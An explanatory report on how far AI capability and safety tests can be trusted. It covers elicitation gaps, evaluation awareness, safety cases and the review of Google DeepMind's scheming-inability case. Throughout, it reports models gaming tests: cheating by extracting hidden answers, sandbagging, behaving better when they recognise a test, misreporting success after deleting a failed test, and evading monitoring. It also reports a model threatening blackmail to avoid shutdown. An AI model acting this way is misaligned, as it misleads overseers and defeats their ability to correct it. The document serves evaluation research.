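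The same training sometimes improved models with no hidden capability, so testers can't tell from an improvement whether they uncovered an existing capability or taught a new one. The distinction hardly matters if attackers will also be able to train the model, but if customers can only type prompts, the score after training may overstate what they could get from the model.

### What a failed attempt is worth

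A laboratory that tests drinking water for bacteria also tests a sample with added bacteria, called a positive control. If the test misses the added bacteria, a negative result on the drinking water means little. For an AI evaluation, the positive control is a model that the testers know has the capability, such as one of the password-locked models. By running their whole procedure on several such models, the testers can estimate how often it finds a capability that is present.

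They also need to know how often the procedure reports success with a model that isn't dangerous. Kaur shows why with invented figures. Suppose a red team gets a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. It fails with 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, so a failure is nine times as likely if the model is safe. A failure therefore shifts the odds ninefold in favour of safety, and a developer who began with even odds should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10% after seeing one.

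Suppose instead that the red team succeeds with 90% of dangerous models but also with 85% of safe ones, perhaps because it counts any chemistry answer that sounds alarming. It then fails with 10% of dangerous models and 15% of safe ones, so a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5 and lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 40%. Five separate failures shift the odds by a factor of about 7.6, which is less than the shift from one failure by the better procedure.

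| Succeeds with dangerous models | Succeeds with safe models | Shift in the odds after one failure | Chance that the model is dangerous, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9-fold | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5-fold | 40% |

This counts against the strong reading of Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion, because a failed attempt by a procedure that discriminates well is substantial evidence that the capability is absent. In Kaur's example, a harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts in the worse system and half as often in the better one. Testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies in that case to match the ninefold shift.

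The calculation treats the whole campaign as one trial, so an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has completed only one. For a second trial, other people have to start again without knowing what the first team did. Even then, both teams may overlook the same method, such as sending a photograph, in which case the second failure is weaker evidence that the capability is absent than the calculation suggests.

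Both percentages are also hard to measure. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models suitable as positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed with them. Testing only a few controls also leaves the success rate uncertain. If a procedure finds the capability in all ten of ten control models, its true success rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). If the procedure also reports the capability in 10% of safe models, a failure to find it then shifts the odds toward the model being safe by a factor of about 3.5, compared with nine if the true success rate were 90%.

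Estimating how often the procedure succeeds with safe models is even harder, because someone has to establish that those models are safe. The controls must also resemble the model being tested. A procedure that unlocks every password-locked model may do worse with a model that deliberately underperforms and resists the testers' efforts.

### Later tools and later models

A model's failure on a test can be good evidence that it lacks a capability, then later stop being good evidence even though the model hasn't changed. GPT-4 Turbo was the same model before and after Project Zero built its harness. Anyone who had relied on the earlier score of 0.05 would have had to reconsider a system that customers were already using. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

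Developers also want test results to cover models they haven't built yet, so they can keep training without testing every day. The usual plan is to look for warning capabilities, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For network attacks, a warning capability might be breaking into a small, poorly defended server. If the model can't do that, the developer assumes that a somewhat stronger version still can't break into a bank's network. The distance between the warning and the danger is the safety buffer. According to Barnett and Thiergart, Anthropic's first safety policy and Google DeepMind's framework discussed such a buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's framework relied on one implicitly.

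The buffer between a warning capability and the dangerous one that follows has to be longer than the interval between tests plus the time it takes to act. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs two months to install safeguards. In the worst case, the warning capability appears the day after a test, so the dangerous one must lag at least five months behind it. The current model's results don't show how long that lag will be, and progress can be very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and by September Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. These are puzzle games, and dangerous skills may develop more slowly, but a developer who considered 7.8% comfortably far from human performance would have had about two months to act.

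The warning sign may also not appear before the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single cause could produce both at once. A better harness might be such a cause, since a debugger that helps a model with a small server probably helps it with a large one too. And if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour rather than from its users, testing after training may be too late, because the developer will already have been running the model.

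Warning capabilities work best when the dangerous task requires them, as guiding a novice through making a virus requires basic knowledge of viruses. Even then, the model must be unable to avoid the step or learn it on the spot. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can rule out learning on the spot. Language models pick up skills from material in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails at each step of an attack might manage all of them with a manual in its prompt.

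They recommend setting conservative red lines, well below the level that would be dangerous if tests were reliable, and halting development when a model crosses one until the developer has a better argument for safety. They admit they can't say exactly how conservative the red lines should be. Past elicitation gaps are a natural guide, but they vary greatly between models. With one attempt at each buffer-overflow task, Naptime doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's published score, from 0.02 to 0.04, and multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's by fourteen. A safety margin based on GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo.

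## When the system can recognise or game the test

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI assistants to pay its suppliers. The assistant must ask a manager before paying any invoice over £5,000. The steady assistant always asks. The test-wise assistant asks only when something suggests a tester invented the invoice, such as a supplier called Example Supplies Ltd. Otherwise it pays at once, because that finishes the job sooner. The company gives each assistant 520 mock invoices, and both ask the manager every time.

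If the test-wise assistant recognised all 520 invoices as mock, both assistants were certain to pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the company can't tell from the result which assistant it has. Running more mock invoices won't help if the assistant recognises those too. A mock invoice can expose the test-wise assistant only if the assistant mistakes it for a real one, and the company can't tell from a set of correct results whether that ever happened.

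A company that looks only at outputs has to assume either that the assistant can't recognise the tests or that recognising them doesn't change its behaviour. It needs other evidence for that assumption, such as records of real payments or measurements taken inside the model.

Training might produce something like the test-wise assistant, even though nobody would build it on purpose. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe how OpenAI's models came to reason more during training about how a task will be graded or monitored. They call this metagaming and suspect that it helps a model earn rewards on many kinds of training task, so heavy training may favour it. They also say that it does no harm in itself. A model that considers how it will be graded may still answer honestly.

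### Four things that are easy to confuse

| | What the invoice assistant might do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a test (evaluation awareness) | Remark in its reasoning that the supplier looks invented | Such remarks, or matching activity inside the model, occur more often in tests than in real work |
| Behaving differently because of it | Ask the manager only when the supplier looks invented | Its behaviour changes when testers change only the signs of a test |
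| Cheating (scoring by an illegitimate route) | Enter the manager's approval itself | The log shows the forbidden step, or the score falls once testers block it |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | Get sums wrong because high scorers will lose access to the bank account | Its performance improves when testers reverse the incentive |

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it always does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance and quotes the document in which Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. An agent can also cheat without thinking it is being tested, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut in real work.

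Sandbagging is the hardest of the four to establish, because a low score usually has a more ordinary cause, such as a poor prompt or a lack of skill. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to thresholds informed by evaluations. A developer could therefore release a model with too few safeguards because the model had hidden a dangerous capability. OpenAI added sandbagging to its safety framework as a research category in April 2025.

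Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a well-controlled test for sandbagging. Testers tell the model that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold will prevent its deployment. In the control version, scoring below that threshold will prevent it. As OpenAI's o3 was trained, its reasoning referred to the evaluation increasingly often, but only in the version that gave it a reason to underperform. Both versions told the model that it was being tested, so recognition alone can't explain the difference. In the version that rewarded underperformance, the released o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of training.

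### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can make a capability score almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

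METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and doing so gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

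Counting a cheated task as a failure assumes the model could not have done it honestly. Nobody knows whether it could have, because it didn't need to try, and if it could have, the 11.3-hour figure is too low. Counting the task as a success treats exploiting a loophole as equal to doing the work, even though the loophole may take minutes and the work would take an engineer all day. Leaving out cheated tasks works only if they resemble the others, and a model may well cheat most on tasks it finds hard.

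METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR adds that task wording and harness prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report this behaviour, the company would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This is only modest reassurance, because catching clumsy misbehaviour is weak evidence of how often careful misbehaviour goes undetected. METR also warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

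### When the cheating rate falls

By the end of 2026, some models were cheating much less in tests. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often models gamed the scoring across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The low figure could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is less inclined to cheat, or that it is better at noticing when somebody is checking for cheating.

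A small experiment with an Anthropic model shows why the second explanation deserves attention. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in honeypots, environments that offer a tempting chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. In one honeypot where Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

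Since only that line changed, this is evidence that a test changed the model's behaviour, at least in that environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had flawed scoring but wasn't designed as a honeypot. peralice concluded that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and mainly avoids recognisable traps. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also concerns a different model from the one with Gray Swan's lowest score, so it can't establish how to interpret the 0.8%.

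Adding a label works as a check only if the model misbehaves without it. The test-wise invoice assistant already asks the manager about every mock invoice it recognises, so telling it that the invoices are mock would not change its behaviour. The company might then wrongly conclude that the assistant ignores signs of a test.

### What recognition does to behaviour

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the share of these tests in which o3 said it was probably being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that this rise occurred even though the training didn't include alignment tests, and that the model never made such remarks in tests of its capabilities.

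The researchers also edited the model's written reasoning to see whether its remarks about being tested affected its behaviour. Removing these remarks led to more covert misbehaviour and adding them led to less, The Decoder reported. Test awareness therefore made the model look better behaved in those tests than it was.

In a scenario that tests whether a model will falsify safety logs, an early version of o3 showed metagaming in 54.9% of samples and misbehaviour in 95.2%. After further training, the released version showed metagaming in 2.7% and misbehaviour in 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have stopped stating its thoughts about the test. They were still looking for a way to tell which.

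Recognition can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to things like warnings or restrictions during long tasks, both in a safety test and in real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

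The models' success depended on what they guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. Presumably they mistook the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it.

Those two figures show only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. The study covers only six models from one company, and the match between test cases and real ones is approximate. But it is evidence against a simple correction, such as assuming that models always behave a little worse in use than in tests, because the error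 can go either way.

*How we measure alignment*, a statement OpenAI published on 3 December 2026, describes three ways of measuring alignment: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that actively search for faults. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns evaluation awareness can lead the company to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI also says that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

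Newer models seem to notice tests more often. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript of an automated audit for whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. By this measure, 43% of the transcripts showed evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

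cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report which way those choices went or how much they changed. This is a serious gap. If the 43% includes many cases in which Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it recognised an audit, the audit results are too favourable. If the model mostly reacted as OpenAI's did to the warnings, they may be too harsh.

### Are studies of scheming sound?

Researchers have argued for some time about what artificial test scenarios can prove. They disagree most sharply about tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against what its developers or users want.

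In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute criticised many studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and drawing exaggerated conclusions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* says the institute compared these studies to research on apes in the 1970s, when excited scientists misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

Much of the public argument was about one Anthropic study. The researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. News reports often left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said they closed off other options one at a time. If the model tried to email the chief executive, for instance, they added a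 line saying he was on a plane.

Lynch defends this as a way to show people what the danger looks like, and adds that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, says that Anthropic prominently described it as a stress test that doesn't represent normal use. Other researchers say the criticism is too broad. The institute itself said that a 2024 paper led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had a strong control condition, and acknowledged that not all of its objections apply to every study.

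The researchers are right that showing a behaviour is possible has value. Engineers crash cars into walls to learn what happens in a crash, not to estimate how often drivers hit walls. Similarly, the blackmail study supports the claim that a model resorted to blackmail once, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

But the missing controls matter even for the weaker claim. The dispute is about why Claude Opus 4 wrote a threat, not whether it did. To test whether it was trying to avoid being shut down, researchers could keep the affair in the scenario but remove the shutdown plan. If the model still threatened the user just as often, self-preservation would be a poor explanation. The institute wanted controls that could rule out innocent explanations, such as a model only following instructions. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest another: a model may misunderstand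 what an artificial scenario is for.

José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge University, wants researchers to ask how likely a behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it. That takes longer than building a single striking example. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, agrees that machine learning researchers need better training in experimental design. He also thinks AI changes so fast that the field will keep needing quick exploratory work, which seems reasonable as long as readers can tell when a study is exploratory.

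### More realistic tests

The company could make its tests harder to recognise by making them more realistic, with plausible supplier names, old invoices with the usual spelling mistakes, and a mock bank that responds like the real one. But the testers may miss clues that a model notices. Infobae reports that even a simulation built from real conversations can be recognisable as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Testers can check whether a model mentions the test less often, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

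A stronger version starts with real conversations and changes them as little as possible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the rate of misbehaviour as their forecast for real use. After release, they run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

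If a model can't tell a simulation from real use, it can't behave differently in the two. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

The simulation's forecasts of harmful content were compared with real use for several GPT-5 models. For kinds of harmful content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past were right in only 7 of 13. The simulation's forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

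The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive when compared with a simple baseline, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation beat this baseline for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better on average. It did better when rates changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, a form of cheating that turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

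The method relies on future users behaving like recent ones. It covers only one reply at a time, and most of the experiments left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Misbehaviour may not appear in the sample if it is very rare or needs an opportunity that ordinary chats never offer, such as access to a power station's controls.

Outsiders also struggle to repeat such tests. User conversations are private, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies that built the models, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats instead and got weaker but still informative forecasts.

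### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. They identify features, which are patterns of activity that tend to occur with a particular idea, such as "this text is fake". They can then suppress a feature to weaken that idea and see how the model's behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed features related to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

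This is better evidence than the model's own remarks, because it can reveal recognition that the model never puts into words. It could also distinguish the two invoice assistants even if every mock invoice looked fake. But it depends on the researchers having labelled the feature correctly and found all the important ones. A feature for "fake" might also help the model spot a forged invoice, so suppressing it could cause bad behaviour unrelated to tests. A useful control is to suppress unrelated features by the same amount and see whether the model misbehaves just as much.

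Redwood Research proposes measuring how good a model is at noticing audits and hiding its faults from them. A clean audit is more convincing if the model is poor at this, but testers shouldn't expect an audit to catch a badly misaligned model that is good at both. This is a sensible way to decide how much weight to give an audit, but it depends on another capability test. A model that can deliberately underperform might do so on that test too, so a low score is reassuring only if testers have separate grounds for thinking that the model tried.

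### Watching real use

Once a system is in use, developers can observe what it does in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In around 2% of sessions, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and severe attempts to get round monitoring were about as common. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Because these findings needed no artificial scenario, the rates describe real work directly, though only for users like those in the sample.

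Observation still relies on a person or program noticing the misbehaviour, and it may also change the behaviour it is meant to record. Schoen and Nitishinskaya worry about models that behave well only when they believe they are being monitored, a belief that can arise in real use as easily as in a test. OpenAI's records offer some reassurance that such reasoning is rare. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, though that count covers only reasoning that the model wrote down.

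Observation also reveals failures only after they have happened. If the company compared its assistant's real payments with the manager's approvals at the end of each month, it would soon catch the test-wise assistant. By then the assistant might have paid a few large invoices that the manager would have refused, a loss the company can probably afford. But if a model has helped someone make a weapon, its developer can't undo the harm by checking the records a month later.

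## How test results support a claim that a system is safe

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a system before anyone has used it for real work. The developer bases this decision on test results, knowledge of future users, and assumptions that may never have been checked. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers who need assurance often write a safety case. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it.

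In a safety case, the company that wants to run a system has to explain why the system is safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the practice has since spread to military aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. Suppose a railway claims that a new train can stop within 800 metres. Its evidence is a log of fifty braking trials. The argument connecting the two is that the trials used a fully loaded train on wet rails, and the train will never face harder conditions in service. Writers often leave out the argument because it seems obvious, but it can be wrong even when the evidence is accurate. If the railway later runs the train on a steep line, the log is still correct but no longer supports the claim.

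A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would invalidate a step in the safety case. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as when a train takes 900 metres to stop, longer than claimed. Others show that the evidence doesn't adequately support the claim, as when someone discovers that the speedometer read too high during the trials. Engineers can answer a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim (by keeping the train off steep lines, for example), or accept the remaining risk and explain why.

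### A small case for the chatbot

Suppose the developer whose chatbot gave 520 harmless replies claims, "For the next three months, this version of the chatbot, with its filter, is safe enough for customers to use on our website." This is better than claiming "the chatbot is safe", because it names a version, a setting and a period. But the developer needs at least seven steps to get from the test results to this claim.

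| Step | Does the test support it? | What else could support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful replies to harmful requests are the only serious danger | No | A study of the ways the chatbot could cause harm |
| 2. The second model recognises harmful replies | No | Human marks on a sample of the same replies |
| 3. The chatbot fails on less than 0.57% of prompts like these | Yes, at 95% confidence, if step 2 holds and the prompts are independent | More prompts |
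| 4. Harmful requests in use resemble the test prompts | No | Records of real requests and attacks |
| 5. The chatbot doesn't behave better because it recognises a test | No | Comparison with real use, or measurements inside the model |
| 6. Customers will get the tested version for all three months | No | Release records, and a rule that any change requires a new test |
| 7. A failure rate of up to 0.57% is acceptable | No | A decision about how much harm to tolerate |

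The test supports only step 3, and running more prompts would strengthen only that step. No experiment can settle step 7. If the website receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, a failure rate of 0.57% means 570 harmful replies. Somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable, and the decision will be different for insults than for instructions to build a weapon.

Suppose a user photographs a handwritten request, gets a harmful reply and posts it online. This breaks step 4. The developer could test photographs and improve the filter, or stop accepting images and limit the claim to typed requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar example, in which staff responding to a published attack consult the safety case to decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. An announcement that the chatbot is "safe" would not help them decide this.

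### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming. Six outsiders later examined it in detail. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is usable knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
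2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

This is an inability argument. It has to show only that Gemini couldn't do severe harm even if its aims differed from those its developers intended, which is easier than showing that it has the intended aims. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

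The first premise relies on an analogy with employees. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either.

The evidence for the second premise comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test required the model to remove traces of its actions and avoid later detection, and another to get prohibited content past a monitoring program. In most of the situational-awareness tests, the model could finish its task only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file.

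### What the reviewers found

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, which aims for a case that leaves no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield is an author of the review, so he helped judge the case by a method he helped develop. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who write safety cases for their own products.

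The reviewers had limited contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft. They don't report any reply to their findings.

The reviewers found that the case never defined "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had said that society should decide which harms count as severe. Outsiders can't check a claim about severe harm without knowing which harms it covers, so the reviewers defined the term themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

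The case concerned "internal deployment", but it was also unclear whether this meant use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search and Android. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as a research exercise. They applied the standards for a release decision, which are too strict for a research exercise.

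Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests measured much the same ability, noticing that a configuration file had to change, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail a test because it gave up too soon, used its tools badly, or understood its situation but did not act on it.

Two of the five stealth tests, on removing traces and evading the monitor, provided useful evidence. A long strategic task was less informative because a model could fail it through poor planning. In another test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected, which gives little support to a claim that they are safe.

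The reviewers used the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio to weigh the results, but gave their verdicts in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show these behaviours on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the underlying capabilities in use. The distinction is sensible, though readers can't tell whether another team would mean the same thing by "moderate".

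The verdict was weaker partly because employees would use more than the bare model. The reviewers sketched a deployed system with eleven components, including memory, tools and human supervisors, and concluded that the tests examined only the language model. Other components could provide what the model lacks. For example, if a prompt tells the model which company is running it and what it can access, the model's inability to work this out alone gives little protection. The reviewers therefore wanted Google DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both abilities, not just one.

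They also found counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a faulty change to a powerful system passed the ordinary checks without anyone having to hide anything.

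Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Both incidents were accidents, while Google DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur could submit the same faulty update and call it a mistake, which would not require exceptional stealth. The safety case therefore needs a better reason for thinking Gemini couldn't do this, although the example doesn't show that it could.

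The reviewers complained that nothing proved the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Nobody knows how to prove that, so their more reasonable complaint is that Google DeepMind neither argued against the possibility nor took any countermeasures. A model with enough situational awareness to be dangerous might also have enough to fail on purpose, so treating its failures as genuine partly assumes that it is safe.

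The reviewers also praised the case for its clearly presented argument, thoughtful tests and unusual openness about its weaknesses, and they commended the decision to publish the tests. Google DeepMind had already raised about half of the defeaters they list, including that models may act too fast for people to supervise and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. But it still expected the case to hold in the near future, and it neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to this company alone.

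### How developers word their claims

Google DeepMind described the same work in several ways. In a diagram of the argument, it claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the abstract, it called the models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. In the main text, it mostly discussed harm through scheming. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the report that accompanied the model, it cited the safety case and said that an early version had not reached the alert threshold for any of the company's "critical capability levels".

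"Could not" is far too strong because it covers accidents and other harms that don't involve scheming, and allows no uncertainty. "Almost certainly" allows some, but a reader can't tell whether it means one chance in twenty or one in a million. The reviewers also found only weak support for the claimed inability. The model card's wording is closest to the evidence because it compares a test result with a threshold. A reader could still easily take it to mean that the model is harmless, although Google DeepMind described thresholds in the safety case as "somewhat arbitrary".

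In the model card, Google DeepMind also assumed that if a model stayed below the alert threshold, untested models developed before the next regular test would not reach the dangerous level either. But developers want models that plan well, understand their situation and can tell what people believe, since these abilities make a better assistant. The company was therefore working to improve some of the abilities whose absence supported its safety case. The reviewers wanted it to state what new behaviour would make the case invalid.

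A claim that matched the evidence might read: "Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show exceptional stealth or situational awareness in these 16 tests. We have not ruled out deliberate underperformance, and the tests did not cover everything employees will use with the model." This is less reassuring, but it would give important information to an employee who plans to connect the model to Google's update system.

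Feakins and colleagues found a similar problem in a published template for a case about cyberattacks. The template included the claim that the system posed "no risk" of a novel cyberattack, and attached evidence to it without an argument connecting the two. No finite set of tests supports "no risk". An anonymous expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* thinks such claims should come with a level of confidence, but says this level is hard to determine.

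### Making developers state their assumptions

Regulators could require developers to write down the steps in their safety argument that their tests don't support. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that developers who rely on evaluations list their assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Developers would also publish the list when it is safe to do so.

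"Declare and Justify" identifies three main assumptions behind a claim that an existing model is safe. The testers must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, their tasks must be good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and they must have gotten the model to show enough of what it can do. A task is a good substitute only if a model that fails it also can't do the dangerous task. Google DeepMind's configuration-file tests do poorly by that standard, because a model that fails to change the file could still find out from a prompt where it is running.

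Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger comes from human attackers, but they see no way to do so yet when it comes from a system acting on its own. They list seven more assumptions behind forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to act. They think several of the seven cannot be justified at present.

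Under their proposal, a regulator could stop development if tests revealed too much danger or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". They say no developer can currently meet that standard for systems that might act autonomously, so a strict regulator would have to stop work on the most advanced models. Supporters may think that is the right result, but a government that disagrees could still require developers to state their assumptions, without taking the power to halt development. Developers would then at least have to give reasons for assuming, for example, that a model tried its best.

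Barnett and Thiergart still want developers to run tests whose assumptions they can't justify, since these tests may reveal a danger.

### A borrowed name

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, object that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the practice. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start designing the system and maintain it until the system goes out of service. AI developers have mostly written about release, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because the test aircraft didn't crash. The success of safety cases in other industries, which advocates often cite, is no reason to expect the same for AI if developers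 leave out the methods those industries use.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the safety case as the last of eight steps in developing a critical system. The earlier steps include describing the system's surroundings, identifying hazards, setting safety requirements and then checking that the finished system meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of this check. They attribute the accidents to mistakes in the requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

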